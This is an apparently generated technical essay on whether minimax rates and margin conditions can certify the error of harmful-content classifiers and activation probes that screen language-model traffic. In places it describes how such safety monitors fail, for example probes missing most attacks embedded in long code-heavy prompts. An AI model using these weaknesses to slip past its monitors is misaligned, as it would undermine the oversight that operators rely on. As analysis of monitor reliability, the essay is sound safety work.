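# Can minimax classification rates and margin conditions bound the error of harmful-content classifiers trained by gradient descent?

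## What would it mean to certify the error rate of a harmful-content classifier?

A harmful-content classifier, or safety filter, is a model that labels text harmful or harmless so that a larger system can block it or let it through. Companies that run large language models (the systems behind chatbots and coding agents) use filters to check both what users send and what the model writes back. Every filter sometimes blocks harmless text, such as a student's innocent question about a virus, and sometimes lets through harmful text, such as a request from someone who wants to grow one. Developers mostly measure how often these errors occur by testing the filter on examples.

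Nonparametric classification theory offers another possibility. Researchers in this branch of statistics study how well any method can learn to classify from examples without assuming that the data follow a particular formula. Their theorems bound a learned classifier's error before anyone tests it, and some of the bounds shrink quickly as the number of examples grows. Whether these theorems can help certify a safety filter, which is a neural network trained on labelled text, depends first on what certification would involve.

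### A filter at work

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a deployed filter. Smaller classifiers check each request to the model Claude Fable 5 for risky biology. If one flags the request, Opus 5, a model less capable in biology, answers instead. At launch, the classifiers diverted almost every biology query by design. A retrained version cut these diversions by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests.

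A harmful-content classifier's verdict depends on a numerical score. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) gives the rule for filters built at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The filters are probes, small classifiers that take as input the language model's activations, which are vectors of numbers the model already computes as it processes text. A probe converts the activations into a single number, maps it to the range from 0 to 1, and compares the result with a threshold τ. If the result is above τ, the system can intervene; otherwise, the model continues writing.

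A newer probe from Reflection AI works the same way but gives a new score after every token (a word or fragment of a word), so an alarm can go off partway through a request or reply. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports that the probe has about 350,000 adjustable parameters, a tiny fraction of the number in the model it monitors.

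The choice of threshold reflects which errors the operator most wants to avoid. Kramár and colleagues picked the threshold τ that minimised a weighted error on validation data, which is kept apart from training. They gave a weight of 50 to a false alarm on ordinary traffic, 5 to a missed attack, and 2 to a false alarm on a legitimate security question that resembles an attack. Alfano and colleagues instead allowed their probe to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions. At that threshold, it caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in the test set. Anthropic describes a "safety margin", which sets the boundary cautiously enough that the filter blocks some requests that are very likely benign.

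### How developers train one

The developer starts with texts labeled 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless, and a network whose scores are of little use at first. The network computes a score s for each text, and the cross-entropy loss measures how badly that score fits the label. The loss is −log s if the text is labeled harmful and −log(1 − s) if it is labeled harmless, so a text labeled harmful has a loss of 0.11 if it scores 0.9 and 2.30 if it scores 0.1. Gradient descent computes how the total loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, shifts all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

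Kramár and colleagues ran this for 1,000 passes over the training set, using AdamW, a common variant that adapts the step size for each parameter. They repeated this 100 times for each design, from different random starting points, and kept the run with the lowest validation loss.

Other developers start with whole language models, which are much bigger than a probe. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2025) further trained models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on more than 1.19 million labelled samples. One version of the resulting filter writes its verdict as text. Another, trained with cross-entropy, has small classification heads on its last layer that give probabilities at every token.

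OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) makes a point about filters of this kind that is easy to miss: the classifier never sees the safety policy. It gets examples that somebody labelled under the policy, and has to infer the rule from them. (The product that OpenAI was announcing takes the written policy as an input. Even so, the company found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still beat it.)

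The labels are the only definition of harm that such a filter gets, and they now come largely from other models. In Alfano and colleagues' corpus, an LLM judge splits each conversation into chunks and works through a fixed graph of policy questions for each chunk. The Qwen Team had several of its models vote on the labels, checked the results against a small set of human labels, and reports that some noise remained. Anthropic builds its training data from a written set of rules. In each case, the filter's "error" means its disagreement with the labelling process. If that process is wrong about what is harmful, a filter that copies it perfectly will repeat its mistakes and still have an error rate of zero.

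### The error that no filter can avoid

The standard mathematical set-up appears in Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*. Write X for an input and Y for its label, and suppose that some probability distribution governs the pair. The training set consists of n pairs, each an independent draw from that same distribution. Everything else follows from one function,

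η(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x),

the probability of harm: the chance that the labelling process labels input x harmful. It belongs to the traffic and the labellers, and exists whether or not anyone has trained a filter.

η(x) is not always 0 or 1, because labels can be inconsistent. Two careful labellers can read the same request differently, and a judge model can answer the same request differently at different times. Where η(x) = 0.6, the best a filter can do is call the input harmful, which will be wrong 40% of the time.

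The misclassification rate of a filter f is R(f) = P(f(X) ≠ Y), the probability that its output differs from the label on a random input. The Bayes classifier, which labels x harmful exactly when η(x) is above 1/2, has the lowest possible misclassification rate, called the Bayes risk. A filter's excess risk is its misclassification rate minus the Bayes risk. Audibert and Tsybakov express this excess as the average of |2η(x) − 1| over all inputs, counting inputs on which the filter and the Bayes classifier agree as zero. The formula holds because, when the two disagree, the filter is wrong with the larger of the probabilities η(x) and 1 − η(x), the Bayes classifier is wrong with the smaller, and the difference is |2η(x) − 1|.

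Suppose a coding assistant receives only three kinds of prompt, with the shares and values of η below. The last two columns give the errors each verdict would add, as a percentage of all traffic.

| Kind of prompt | Share of traffic | η | Errors if the filter passes it | Errors if the filter blocks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding question | 90% | 0.02 | 1.80% | 88.20% |
| Request to scan a network, owner not mentioned | 4% | 0.60 | 2.40% | 1.60% |
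| Plain request for malware | 6% | 0.98 | 5.88% | 0.12% |

The Bayes classifier chooses the action with the smaller figure in each row. It passes the coding questions and blocks the other two kinds, for a Bayes risk of 1.80 + 1.60 + 0.12 = 3.52%. A filter that also passes the network scans errs on 1.80 + 2.40 + 0.12 = 4.32% of traffic, an excess risk of 0.8 percentage points. The formula gives the same result, 0.04 × |2 × 0.6 − 1| = 0.008.

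Most of this filter's errors, then, have nothing to do with the filter. It is also worth noticing how cheap its one real mistake was. Getting the scans wrong costs 0.8 points because the labels there are close to a coin toss, while passing the malware would have cost 5.76. Mistakes are easy to make where η is near 1/2, and they cost little there; the margin condition, an assumption about how much of the traffic lies in that region, exploits this. (The misclassification rate also counts a needless block and a missed attack as equally bad, so it is a different thing from the miss rate, the share of harmful inputs that get through.)

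The average cross-entropy loss on an input x is smallest when the score s equals η(x). For example, if η(x) = 0.6, the average loss is −0.6 log s − 0.4 log(1 − s), which is smallest at s = 0.6. With enough data, a flexible enough network and successful optimization, the score therefore approaches η(x), and a threshold of 1/2 reproduces the Bayes classifier.

That holds only for the distribution of the training set, though, which developers adjust freely. The Qwen Team found that doubling the proportion of safe examples, compared with an even mix, made its model reclassify some borderline texts from unsafe to safe. In the example, doubling the weight of the harmless labels likewise turns the network scans' 0.6 into 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.8), or about 0.43, and the best verdict changes from block to pass. Alfano and colleagues give harmful and harmless chunks equal total weight in training, although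 the harmless ones outnumber the harmful by more than three to one. There are good practical reasons to do this, but the score then estimates the probability of harm in an adjusted mixture, and a threshold of 1/2 on it no longer corresponds to η = 1/2 in the traffic.

### From an error rate to a certificate

A certificate is a number, computed from known quantities, that bounds the error of a particular filter on particular traffic with stated confidence. For example, we might certify with 95% confidence that a filter errs on at most 5% of the prompts it will receive. Here, 95% confidence means that the procedure used to compute the bound gives a false bound for at most one in twenty of the random samples it could have received.

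Machine-learning researchers already compute such certificates. *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* (2020) derives high-probability upper bounds on a trained network's error from its error on the data and other computable quantities. *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks* (2021) compares bounds of this type with the simpler method of testing on held-out labelled examples. A certificate for a safety filter in use must apply to the filter the developer actually trained, contain only constants whose values are known, and hold on deployment traffic.

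The certificate must concern this particular filter, but Audibert and Tsybakov bound the expected excess risk, which is an average over all the training sets that could have been drawn. Suppose that in the three-prompt example a training method finds the Bayes classifier on three training sets out of four, and on the fourth produces the filter that passes network scans. The expected excess risk is 0.2 points, but neither filter has that excess risk. Because excess risk is never negative, Markov's inequality implies that the chance of it reaching twenty times its mean is at most one in twenty. A bound of 0.2 points on the average therefore gives a bound of only 4 points at 95% confidence for a single filter. Training also begins from a random starting point, so the same data and code give a different filter on each run. *Tighter risk certificates* gives bounds for a randomised network, which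 draws its weights from a learned distribution, so they don't apply directly to an ordinary deployed filter, whose weights are fixed.

A certificate needs numerical values for the constants in a bound. Audibert and Tsybakov write these constants as C and note that their values may differ from line to line, which is normal in a paper about rates. Suppose a bound on excess risk has the form C/√n, where n is the 1,041,072 labelled chunks on which Alfano and colleagues trained their probe. The bound is about 0.1 percentage points if C is 1 and 9.8 points if C is 100. A certificate also needs the Bayes risk, which must be added to the bound on excess risk to get a bound on error. In the example, the Bayes risk makes up 3.52 of the 4.32 points, but a tester who observes 4.32% can't work out that split from the total alone.

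Deployment traffic may not satisfy the assumption that examples are drawn independently from one distribution. Under that assumption, each training example provides new evidence and future inputs resemble past ones, but neither can be taken for granted here. Alfano and colleagues' million chunks come from 52,387 conversations, about twenty per conversation, and chunks from the same conversation are hardly independent. The Qwen Team deliberately wrote prompts in matched pairs, such as a question about making a bomb and one about making a cake.

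Future inputs can differ drastically from past ones, and a classifier's error rate can change as a result. At the same threshold, one of the probes that Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts missed 9.98% of short attacks but 87.88% of attacks placed in very long prompts full of code. The error rate can also fall. Alfano and colleagues' probe, set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions, flagged 5.44% of harmless sessions in the test set but only 0.56% of those in a separate collection of coding sessions.

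Their evaluation also shows a less obvious way for test traffic to differ from real traffic. When the judge cannot settle whether a chunk is harmful, the chunk is left out of the scoring. Excluding such chunks is reasonable for training, but a deployed filter has to give a verdict on them too. In the three-prompt example, suppose the labellers set aside every network scan as unsettled. The Bayes classifier and the filter that passes scans would then both score an error of exactly 2%, so the test could not distinguish them. A certificate based on that test would be sound for 96% of the traffic but would not cover the other 4%.

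A rate describes how fast a method's excess risk falls as the number of training examples, n, grows. At a rate of n^(−1/2), four times as much data halves the bound, whatever its starting value. A minimax rate is the fastest rate that any method can guarantee across a whole class of distributions, judged by the distribution on which the method does worst. Researchers can use it to judge whether more data will help and which methods waste data. But an operator with one finished filter and a fixed training set needs to know how often that filter is wrong, which a rate doesn't establish.

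The question is whether we can derive a numerical bound, with every constant filled in, on this filter's error on the prompts people will actually send it. The filter is a network trained by gradient descent on labelled text, and the bound may rely on assumptions about how smoothly η varies and how much traffic lies near η = 1/2.

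## How do minimax rates and the margin condition bound classification error?

A bound on excess risk has to assume something about the traffic and its labels, because sample size alone cannot guarantee a low error. Suppose a filter's traffic consists of 2n different prompts, all equally common, each labelled by a coin toss. The labels then stay fixed, so η is 0 or 1 everywhere and the Bayes risk is zero. A developer who trains on n examples sees at most half of the prompts. The training set contains no information about the labels of the rest, so any filter gets half of those wrong on average, and its expected error is at least 25%. That figure is an average over all possible labellings, so the method's expected error is at least 25% for at least one of them.

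The argument works for every training method and every n. Computer scientists call the result the no-free-lunch theorem, and Hirata (2026) gives a computer-checked proof in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*.

The bad labelling here depends on n, but even on a single, fixed distribution, the error need not fall at a known rate. Some methods do approach the Bayes risk on every distribution. For example, the k-nearest-neighbour rule, which takes a majority vote among the k training examples closest to the input, does so if k grows with n but more slowly than n. However, Devroye and Lugosi (1995) describe a result that limits what can be said about the rate. For any method and any sequence of numbers that shrinks to zero, however slowly, some fixed distribution keeps the method's expected excess risk at or above that sequence (up to a total error of one half) for infinitely many n.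 No rule therefore reaches the Bayes risk at a specified rate for all distributions, which Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi (1996) call disappointing in *Slow Rates of Convergence*.

### Two kinds of smoothness

The coin-toss labels are hopeless because the label of one prompt is no guide to the label of a similar one. Smoothness assumptions rule this out. They treat each input as a point x in a space of d dimensions, for example the d activations that a probe reads, and require nearby points to have similar probabilities of harm. In the simplest case, β = 1, the requirement is

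|η(x) − η(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

for some constant L. If L = 2, two inputs at a distance of 0.05 have probabilities of harm that differ by at most 0.1. For β below 1, the right-hand side becomes L‖x − x′‖^β, which lets η change more abruptly over short distances. For β above 1, η must have derivatives up to the largest whole number strictly below β, and the Taylor polynomial built from them at x must predict η(x′) to within L‖x − x′‖^β. Mathematicians call the functions that meet this requirement a Hölder class. The larger β is, the more an estimator can learn about η at one point from examples some distance away.

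The other approach assumes a smooth boundary for the decision region, the set of inputs that the Bayes classifier labels harmful. Mammen and Tsybakov (1999) took this approach in *Smooth Discrimination Analysis*. In their main example, the region is the part of a cube below a surface that has, roughly speaking, s bounded derivatives. They measure the richness of a class of regions by an exponent ρ. Approximating every region in the class to within ε takes up to about exp(Aε^(−ρ)) candidates, for some constant A. For these surfaces ρ = (d − 1)/s, so smoother boundaries make a smaller class.

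Neither assumption implies the other. η can jump from 0.1 to 0.9 across a flat boundary, or vary gently while the line where it equals 1/2 is irregular. It is also not obvious that either assumption holds for real data. *When do Support Vector Machines learn fast?* remarks that a conditional probability with several continuous derivatives seems unlikely in many real classification problems.

### The margin condition

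Mistakes cost little where η is close to 1/2. The margin condition adds that such inputs are also rare. It requires constants C₀ > 0 and α ≥ 0 such that, for every t > 0,

P(0 < |η(X) − 1/2| ≤ t) ≤ C₀ t^α.

The left-hand side is the share of traffic whose probability of harm lies within t of 1/2. It excludes inputs with η exactly 1/2, because both verdicts are equally good for them. When α = 0, the condition adds no assumption, and a larger α means this share shrinks faster as t approaches 0.

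Mammen and Tsybakov introduced the margin condition for a slightly different task, deciding which of two probability densities produced an observation. Their version limited the region where the two densities are nearly equal. *Optimal Aggregation of Classifiers in Statistical Learning* (Tsybakov, 2004) applied the condition to classification, with a parameter κ equal to (1 + α)/α. The condition restricts the values of η and does not by itself describe how far inputs lie from a boundary.

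Some one-dimensional examples show what α measures. Let x be uniform between 0 and 1. If η(x) = x, the share of inputs with η(x) within t of 1/2 is 2t, so α = 1. If η(x) = 1/2 + 4(x − 1/2)³, the curve flattens as it passes 1/2, the share is 2(t/4)^(1/3), and α is only 1/3. At t = 0.004, the share is 20% for this curve and 0.8% for the straight line. If η jumps past 1/2 so that no input has η(x) within some distance t₀ of 1/2, the problem has a hard margin, written α = ∞. The coding assistant with three kinds of prompt has a hard margin because its closest value of η to 1/2 is 0.60.

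### How the bound works

A plug-in classifier estimates η from the training data and labels an input x harmful when the estimate η̂(x) is at least 1/2. A filter that thresholds a probability score at 1/2 is a plug-in classifier if the score estimates η.

The older analysis of plug-in classifiers bounds the excess risk by twice the average of |η̂(x) − η(x)|. For η of smoothness β, this gives a rate of n^(−β/(2β+d)), which is slower than n^(−1/2) for every β and gets much worse as d grows. Mammen and Tsybakov concluded that plug-in rules always have such slow rates, but the average includes many estimation errors that don't change the classification. For example, if η(x) = 0.98, a poor estimate of 0.80 still gives the right classification.

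Audibert and Tsybakov count only the inaccuracy that changes a verdict. If η(x) = 0.6, the classifier errs there (that is, departs from the Bayes classifier) only if η̂(x) falls below 0.5, so the estimate must be off by more than 0.1. In general, the plug-in classifier departs from the Bayes classifier only where

|η̂(x) − η(x)| ≥ |η(x) − 1/2|.

Now choose a small distance δ and split the inputs into those with η within δ of 1/2 and those with η further away.

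On the near inputs, assume the worst, that the classifier gets every one of them wrong. A wrong verdict costs |2η(x) − 1|, which is at most 2δ here, and by the margin condition these inputs make up at most C₀δ^α of the traffic. The near part therefore costs at most

2δ × C₀δ^α = 2C₀δ^(1+α).

The extra 1 in the exponent comes from the small excess error that each mistake adds, and the α comes from the rarity of the inputs on which such mistakes can happen.

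The far inputs need a property of the estimator. Audibert and Tsybakov require that at almost every x, and for every δ,

P(|η̂(x) − η(x)| ≥ δ) ≤ C₁ exp(−C₂ aₙ δ²).

The probability is over the draw of the training set, and aₙ grows with n. It can be read as the effective number of training examples that inform the estimate of η at x. Large errors in the estimate therefore become exponentially rare as aₙ grows.

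To add up the far part, they cut it into shells. In shell j, the distance of η from 1/2 lies between 2^(j−1)δ and 2^j δ. A mistake there costs at most 2 × 2^j δ. The shell holds at most C₀(2^j δ)^α of the traffic. And a mistake requires the estimate to be off by at least 2^(j−1)δ, which has probability at most C₁ exp(−C₂ aₙ 4^(j−1) δ²). The product of the three is

2C₀C₁ (2^j δ)^(1+α) exp(−C₂ aₙ 4^(j−1) δ²).

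Both the cost of a mistake and the permitted share of traffic grow from shell to shell, but the exponential shrinks much faster. Take δ = 1/√aₙ, and for illustration let α = 1 and C₂ = 1. Apart from the common factor 2C₀C₁δ², the first three shells contribute 1.47, 0.29 and 0.000007. The whole far part is thus a constant times δ^(1+α), the same order as the near part. A much larger δ would make the near part dominate, and a much smaller one would leave shells in which the exponential is not yet small. With this choice,

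excess risk ≤ C aₙ^(−(1+α)/2).

It remains to find aₙ. Audibert and Tsybakov use a local polynomial estimator, which fits a polynomial to the labels of the training examples within a distance of about h from x. There are about nh^d such examples, so the random error of the fit is about 1/√(nh^d). The polynomial also misses some of the true shape of η, by about h^β. A wider neighbourhood reduces the first error and increases the second, and the two are equal at h = n^(−1/(2β+d)). The effective number of examples is then nh^d = n^(2β/(2β+d)), which is aₙ. Substituting it gives the main result:

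excess risk ≤ C n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)).

With α = 0 this is the old slow rate, and the margin condition multiplies its exponent by 1 + α.

The count of nh^d neighbours relies on Audibert and Tsybakov's strong density assumption, which says that wherever inputs occur, their density lies between two positive constants, and that the region where they occur has no infinitely thin spikes. The constant C depends on those two density limits, on β, d and L, and on the constants in the margin condition. Part of C comes from the smallest possible eigenvalue of a certain matrix. The proof uses a compactness argument to show that this eigenvalue is positive, but does not compute it.

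The exponential inequality gives a faster rate than a bound on average squared error alone. If we know only that the average squared error of η̂ falls at its best possible rate, n^(−2β/(2β+d)), the margin condition still helps, but Audibert and Tsybakov's conversion gives an exponent 2/(2 + α) times as large, or two thirds of the full exponent when α = 1. The exponent is smaller because the average error can be small even if large errors are concentrated where η is near 1/2. The same reduction in the exponent can affect any method, including neural networks, for which researchers can bound only the average squared error.

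### Traffic with thin patches

Text doesn't obviously spread itself evenly over a region of d-dimensional space. Audibert and Tsybakov also treat the case in which the density of inputs can fall to zero, so that parts of the traffic have hardly any training examples nearby. The best guaranteed rate is then

n^(−β(1+α)/((2+α)β+d)).

Without a density floor, the exponent's denominator has an extra αβ term, which makes the rate slower whenever α is above zero. For example, if α = d/β, the rate is n^(−1/2), compared with n^(−(β+d)/(2β+d)) with a density floor. No value of α makes the rate faster than 1/n, although large values bring it close.

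A hybrid method attains this rate. It lays a fine grid over the functions η of smoothness β, turns each function on the grid into a classifier by thresholding it at 1/2, and picks the classifier with the fewest training errors. The upper bound requires inputs to lie in a bounded region but doesn't require them to have a density. That makes it the more plausible of the two for text, but its proof relies on a search over the grid that is impractical in high dimension.

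### Exponential rates under a hard margin

If η never comes within t₀ of 1/2 (except possibly by equalling it), the near part of the split disappears. The classifier errs only where the estimate is off by more than t₀, so the excess risk is at most P(|η̂(X) − η(X)| > t₀). There is no longer any reason to shrink the neighbourhood as n grows. It is enough to fix h once, so small that the polynomial misses η by less than t₀, and let the examples pile up. Under the strong density assumption, Audibert and Tsybakov obtain

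excess risk ≤ C₄ exp(−C₅ n).

This holds for any smoothness β above zero. An exponentially falling error is about the best guarantee a certifier could get from a theorem of this kind, but the bound becomes informative only when n is large compared with 1/(h^d t₀²). This is because C₅ in the proof is proportional to h^d t₀², where h is at most a constant times t₀^(1/β). When h is below 1, the n required grows exponentially with the dimension d.

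A hard margin is also difficult to reconcile with smoothness. If η satisfies the smoothness condition with β = 1, then an input with η above 1/2 + t₀ and one with η below 1/2 − t₀ must be more than 2t₀/L apart. A gap of at least that width, containing no inputs, must therefore separate the harmful inputs from the harmless ones. Audibert and Tsybakov note that such a gap is enough to make the two assumptions compatible, and believe that it is close to necessary. For a filter, the gap would mean that no sequence of small rewordings, each a prompt somebody might send, leads from a clearly harmless request to a clearly harmful one.

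### Why no method can guarantee more

An upper bound on error might shrink slowly only because the proof is loose. To rule this out, Audibert and Tsybakov construct a family of problems that satisfy all the assumptions and show that no method's worst-case error over the family can shrink at a faster rate than the bound.

They divide a cube into q^d small cells. In m of these cells, η lies above or below 1/2 by about q^(−β), the largest bump the smoothness assumption permits in a cell of width 1/q. Everywhere else η equals 1/2. Each of the m cells receives a share w of the traffic. To classify well, a method must learn separately for each cell whether the bump points up or down, because the direction in one cell can't be inferred from the direction in another.

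About nw training examples fall in each cell. Finding the more likely label in a cell is like telling a coin biased toward heads by q^(−β) from one equally biased toward tails, which takes roughly q^(2β) tosses. If nw is smaller than that, every method does little better than guessing and gets a fixed fraction of the cells wrong, which adds about m × w × q^(−β) to the error. Assouad's lemma makes this precise for all classifiers at once.

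In the hard cells, the probability that an item is harmful is within about q^(−β) of 1/2, so the margin condition limits their total traffic, mw, to at most a constant times q^(−αβ). If the density is bounded below by a positive constant, a cell's share of the traffic is about its share of the volume, so w is about q^(−d). Setting nw equal to q^(2β) then gives q = n^(1/(2β+d)), and the excess error is about q^(−β(1+α)), which matches the rate of the upper bound. The number of hard cells is about q^(d−αβ), and there must be at least one, so the lower bound requires αβ ≤ d. When αβ > d, the theorem does not establish that the rate is the best possible.

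Without a lower bound on the density, the construction can put hard cells everywhere and give each one very little probability. The bumps can then be larger, since even a large bump is hard to detect from a few examples, and the excess error shrinks at the slower rate n^(−β(1+α)/((2+α)β+d)). This version needs no restriction on α and β.

These worst-case distributions are very different from a filter's traffic. As n grows, the share of inputs in the hard cells goes to zero, and for nearly all the other inputs both labels are equally likely, so the Bayes risk is close to 50%. The construction also changes with n, since the cells shrink. Antos and Lugosi point out that the distribution that causes the largest error may be different for each sample size, so minimax lower bounds don't describe how the error falls on any single problem. The error on a fixed problem could fall much faster than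 the bound, even exponentially.

### Why α and β cannot both be large

On paper, the rate n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) can be as fast as one likes, since the exponent grows with α. It beats n^(−1/2) when αβ > d/2. It beats 1/n, which Audibert and Tsybakov call super-fast, when (α − 1)β > d. (The published paper gives the second condition as αβ > d, which does not follow from its own exponent. The preprint, *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers under the margin condition* (2005), has it right.)

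A smooth function cannot cross 1/2 abruptly, which can conflict with the margin condition. In one dimension with β of at least 1, η changes by at most some amount K per unit of distance. Where η crosses from below 1/2 to above it, it has to pass through every value between 1/2 and 1/2 + t for small t, and this takes a stretch of length at least t/K. If the density of inputs is at least μ there, the stretch contains at least a fraction μt/K of the inputs. The margin condition allows at most C₀t^α. When α is greater than 1, C₀t^α is smaller than μt/K for small enough t, so the two requirements contradict each other.

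In d dimensions the crossing takes place along a whole surface, and the preprint's proof builds many separate paths from one side to the other, each of which has to pass slowly through the values just above 1/2. The conclusion is the same. For β below 1, η can climb by t within a distance of about t^(1/β), which relaxes the limit to α ≤ 1/β. In general, with a density floor, η can cross 1/2 in the interior of the data only if

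α · min(1, β) ≤ 1.

So α is at most 1 whenever harmless inputs shade continuously into harmful ones, the data cover the transition, and η has a bounded slope. The best available rate is then n^(−2β/(2β+d)), which is always slower than 1/n. It is faster than n^(−1/2) only if β > d/2, so beating n^(−1/2) requires η to have more derivatives as the input dimension d grows.

Super-fast rates, meaning rates faster than 1/n, do exist, but the distributions that allow them are odd. In Audibert and Tsybakov's example, inputs are spread evenly over a ball and η(x) = 1/2 − C‖x‖², which equals 1/2 at the centre and is lower everywhere else. This function is arbitrarily smooth and satisfies the margin condition with α = d/2, so super-fast rates are possible in three or more dimensions. But the Bayes classifier for this problem labels practically every input harmless, so a safety filter that learned it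 would block almost nothing.

### Learning the decision region directly

An empirical risk minimiser picks, from a set of candidate decision regions, one that makes the fewest mistakes on the training set, without estimating η. The margin condition speeds up its convergence in a different way. Tsybakov shows that under this condition, any region nearly as accurate as the Bayes classifier must also nearly coincide with it. If a region's excess risk is ε, it disagrees with the Bayes classifier on at most a constant times ε^(α/(1+α)) of the traffic.

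This matters because the method compares training errors, and the comparison is noisy. If two classifiers disagree on a share D of the traffic, the difference between their training errors fluctuates by about √(D/n), since the examples on which they agree cancel out. As the candidates close in on the Bayes classifier, D shrinks and so does the noise. For a small class of regions, the method can go wrong by about the ε at which excess risk and noise are equal:

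ε = √(ε^(α/(1+α)) / n), which gives ε = n^(−(1+α)/(2+α)).

This rate ranges from n^(−1/2) with no margin assumption to nearly 1/n when α is large. For richer classes, with an exponent ρ between 0 and 1, Tsybakov proves the rate n^(−(1+α)/(2+α+αρ)) and a matching lower bound for regions with smooth boundaries. The table lists this rate alongside the plug-in and hybrid results.

| What is smooth | No margin assumption | Margin exponent α | Hard margin |
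|---|---|---|---|
| η, and the input density has a floor | n^(−β/(2β+d)) | n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) | exponential in n |
| η, with any input density on a bounded region | n^(−β/(2β+d)) | n^(−β(1+α)/((2+α)β+d)) | close to 1/n as α grows |
| The boundary of the decision region, with ρ < 1 | n^(−1/2) | n^(−(1+α)/(2+α+αρ)) | n^(−1/(1+ρ)) |

The last row doesn't seem to depend on the dimension, and for some years this looked like an argument against plug-in methods. Audibert and Tsybakov reply that the comparison isn't quite fair, because the rows describe different sets of distributions. Whether one assumes a smooth η or a smooth boundary matters more than which method one then uses. The dimension also still enters through ρ = (d − 1)/s, so keeping ρ below 1 requires a boundary with more than d − 1 derivatives.

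Restricting only the decision region also puts a ceiling on the speed. Massart and Nédélec (2006), in *Risk Bounds for Statistical Learning*, study classes of regions with a finite VC dimension V, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. By *Localization of VC Classes* (2016), this is the right measure of complexity for optimal learning when nothing restricts the distribution. Massart and Nédélec assume a hard margin in the form |2η(x) − 1| ≥ h for every x. When h is above √(V/n), the expected excess risk of the empirical risk minimiser is at most a constant times

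(V/(nh)) × (1 + log(nh²/V)),

and no method can guarantee better than a constant times V/(nh). When h is smaller than √(V/n), the margin is too narrow to help and the bound is the ordinary √(V/n). The logarithm is not always an artefact of the proof. For half-spaces, the decision regions of linear classifiers, they show that it has to be there, at least when h is not close to 1.

Under this result, learning is fast when there is a hard margin, meaning that the labels lean clearly one way on every input, even if they are often wrong. Earlier bounds improved on √(V/n) only when the Bayes risk was small. If η takes only the values 1/4 and 3/4, a quarter of all labels go against the Bayes classifier, but h = 1/2 and the excess risk still falls like V/n, up to the logarithm.

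A rate of 1/n is still much slower than an exponential one, and a simple example shows why. Suppose there are V small pockets of inputs, each with a share 1/(nh²) of the traffic, and a class of regions that can label each pocket harmful or harmless independently of the others. About 1/h² training examples land in each pocket, which is too few to determine reliably which label is more likely when the margin is h. A method that guesses wrong on a fixed fraction of the pockets has excess error of about V × 1/(nh²) × h = V/(nh). Smoothness of η and a density floor together rule out such pockets, because every input then has nearby training inputs with the same more likely label, and their number grows in proportion to n. The exponential rate therefore depends on these two assumptions as well as on the hard margin.

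A developer doesn't need to know α to benefit from it. Tsybakov's procedure picks the same classifier whatever the margin is, and a second version also adapts to an unknown ρ, though its rate is worse by a logarithmic factor. *Simultaneous adaptation to the margin and to complexity in classification* gives a computationally feasible form of this adaptation. A certifier does need to know α and C₀, because the value of the bound depends on them.

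Computation is also an obstacle for empirical risk minimisers in general. Mammen and Tsybakov note that finding the best region in a large class takes special numerical procedures, and they cite procedures for convex regions in the plane and two-dimensional regions with monotone boundaries. Tsybakov's theorem also covers the exact minimiser over the whole class, though he concedes that this minimiser might be difficult to compute.

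## What rates are proved for neural networks that fit the data as well as possible?

Most theorems about neural network classifiers, like the classical theorems, bound the error of the empirical risk minimiser, which here is the network in a given set with the lowest loss on the training data. No known method reliably finds that network. Researchers who assume that training does find it have extended the classical rates to networks and, under further assumptions, improved on them.

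### Three sources of error

Let F be the set of networks that training could produce, for example all networks with a given number of layers and weights. A trained network's excess risk is the sum of three parts. The approximation error is the lowest misclassification rate in F minus the Bayes risk. The estimation error is the misclassification rate of the network in F that minimises the training loss, minus the lowest rate in F. It arises because the minimiser is fitted to a finite sample rather than to all traffic. The optimisation error is the trained network's misclassification rate minus the minimiser's. If the Bayes risk is 3.5% and the best network in F misclassifies 4% of traffic, the minimiser 5% and the trained network 5.3%, then the three errors are 0.5, 1 and 0.3 percentage points.

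Enlarging F lowers the approximation error, since some network in it comes closer to the Bayes classifier, but it tends to raise the estimation error, since more of its networks can fit the training labels by chance. For a fixed class of VC dimension V that contains the Bayes classifier, *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (2026) shows that the best method's excess risk, which is all estimation error in this case, is of order ((V + log(1/δ))/n)^((1+α)/(2+α)) with probability 1 − δ. Earlier upper bounds were larger by a logarithmic factor.

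Assuming an exact minimiser sets the optimisation error to zero. The proofs also use the assumption to compare the minimiser with a network f₀ in F that comes close to the Bayes classifier, if F contains one. The minimiser's training loss can't exceed that of f₀. If its loss on fresh data were much higher than that of f₀, the training sample would have to be misleading by at least the difference, and concentration inequalities show that such samples are rare. The argument requires only that nothing in F has a lower training loss than the minimiser, so it doesn't matter how the developer found it.

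### Hinge loss and smooth η

Kim, Ohn and Kim (2019) proved rates of this kind in *Fast convergence rates of deep neural networks for classification* for networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero. Finding the network with the fewest training mistakes is NP-hard, so they minimise the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yf), instead. Here y is 1 for harmful content and −1 for harmless content, and f is the network's output, which can be any real number and is positive when the network classifies the content as harmful.

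Where η = 0.6, the average hinge loss is 1 − 0.2f for f between −1 and 1 and rises beyond 1, so the best output is 1. The same holds wherever η is above 1/2, and the best output is −1 wherever η is below 1/2. The ideal network for this loss is therefore the Bayes classifier.

When η has smoothness β, the minimiser reaches the rate n^(−β(1+α)/((2+α)β+d)), up to powers of log n. This matches the classical rate for inputs whose density has no positive lower bound, and no method can guarantee a faster one. When the decision boundary is assumed to be smooth instead of η, Kim and colleagues get a rate slightly slower than the best possible, though the gap narrows as α grows.

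The right depth, width and number of nonzero weights for the network depend on α and β, which are unknown in practice. One suggested solution is to train networks of several sizes on one part of the data and use the rest to choose among them, which can recover the rate without knowledge of α or β.

The dimension d also remains in the exponent. With 1,000 activations as input and α = β = 1, the exponent is 2/1003, so halving the bound takes about 10^151 times as much data.

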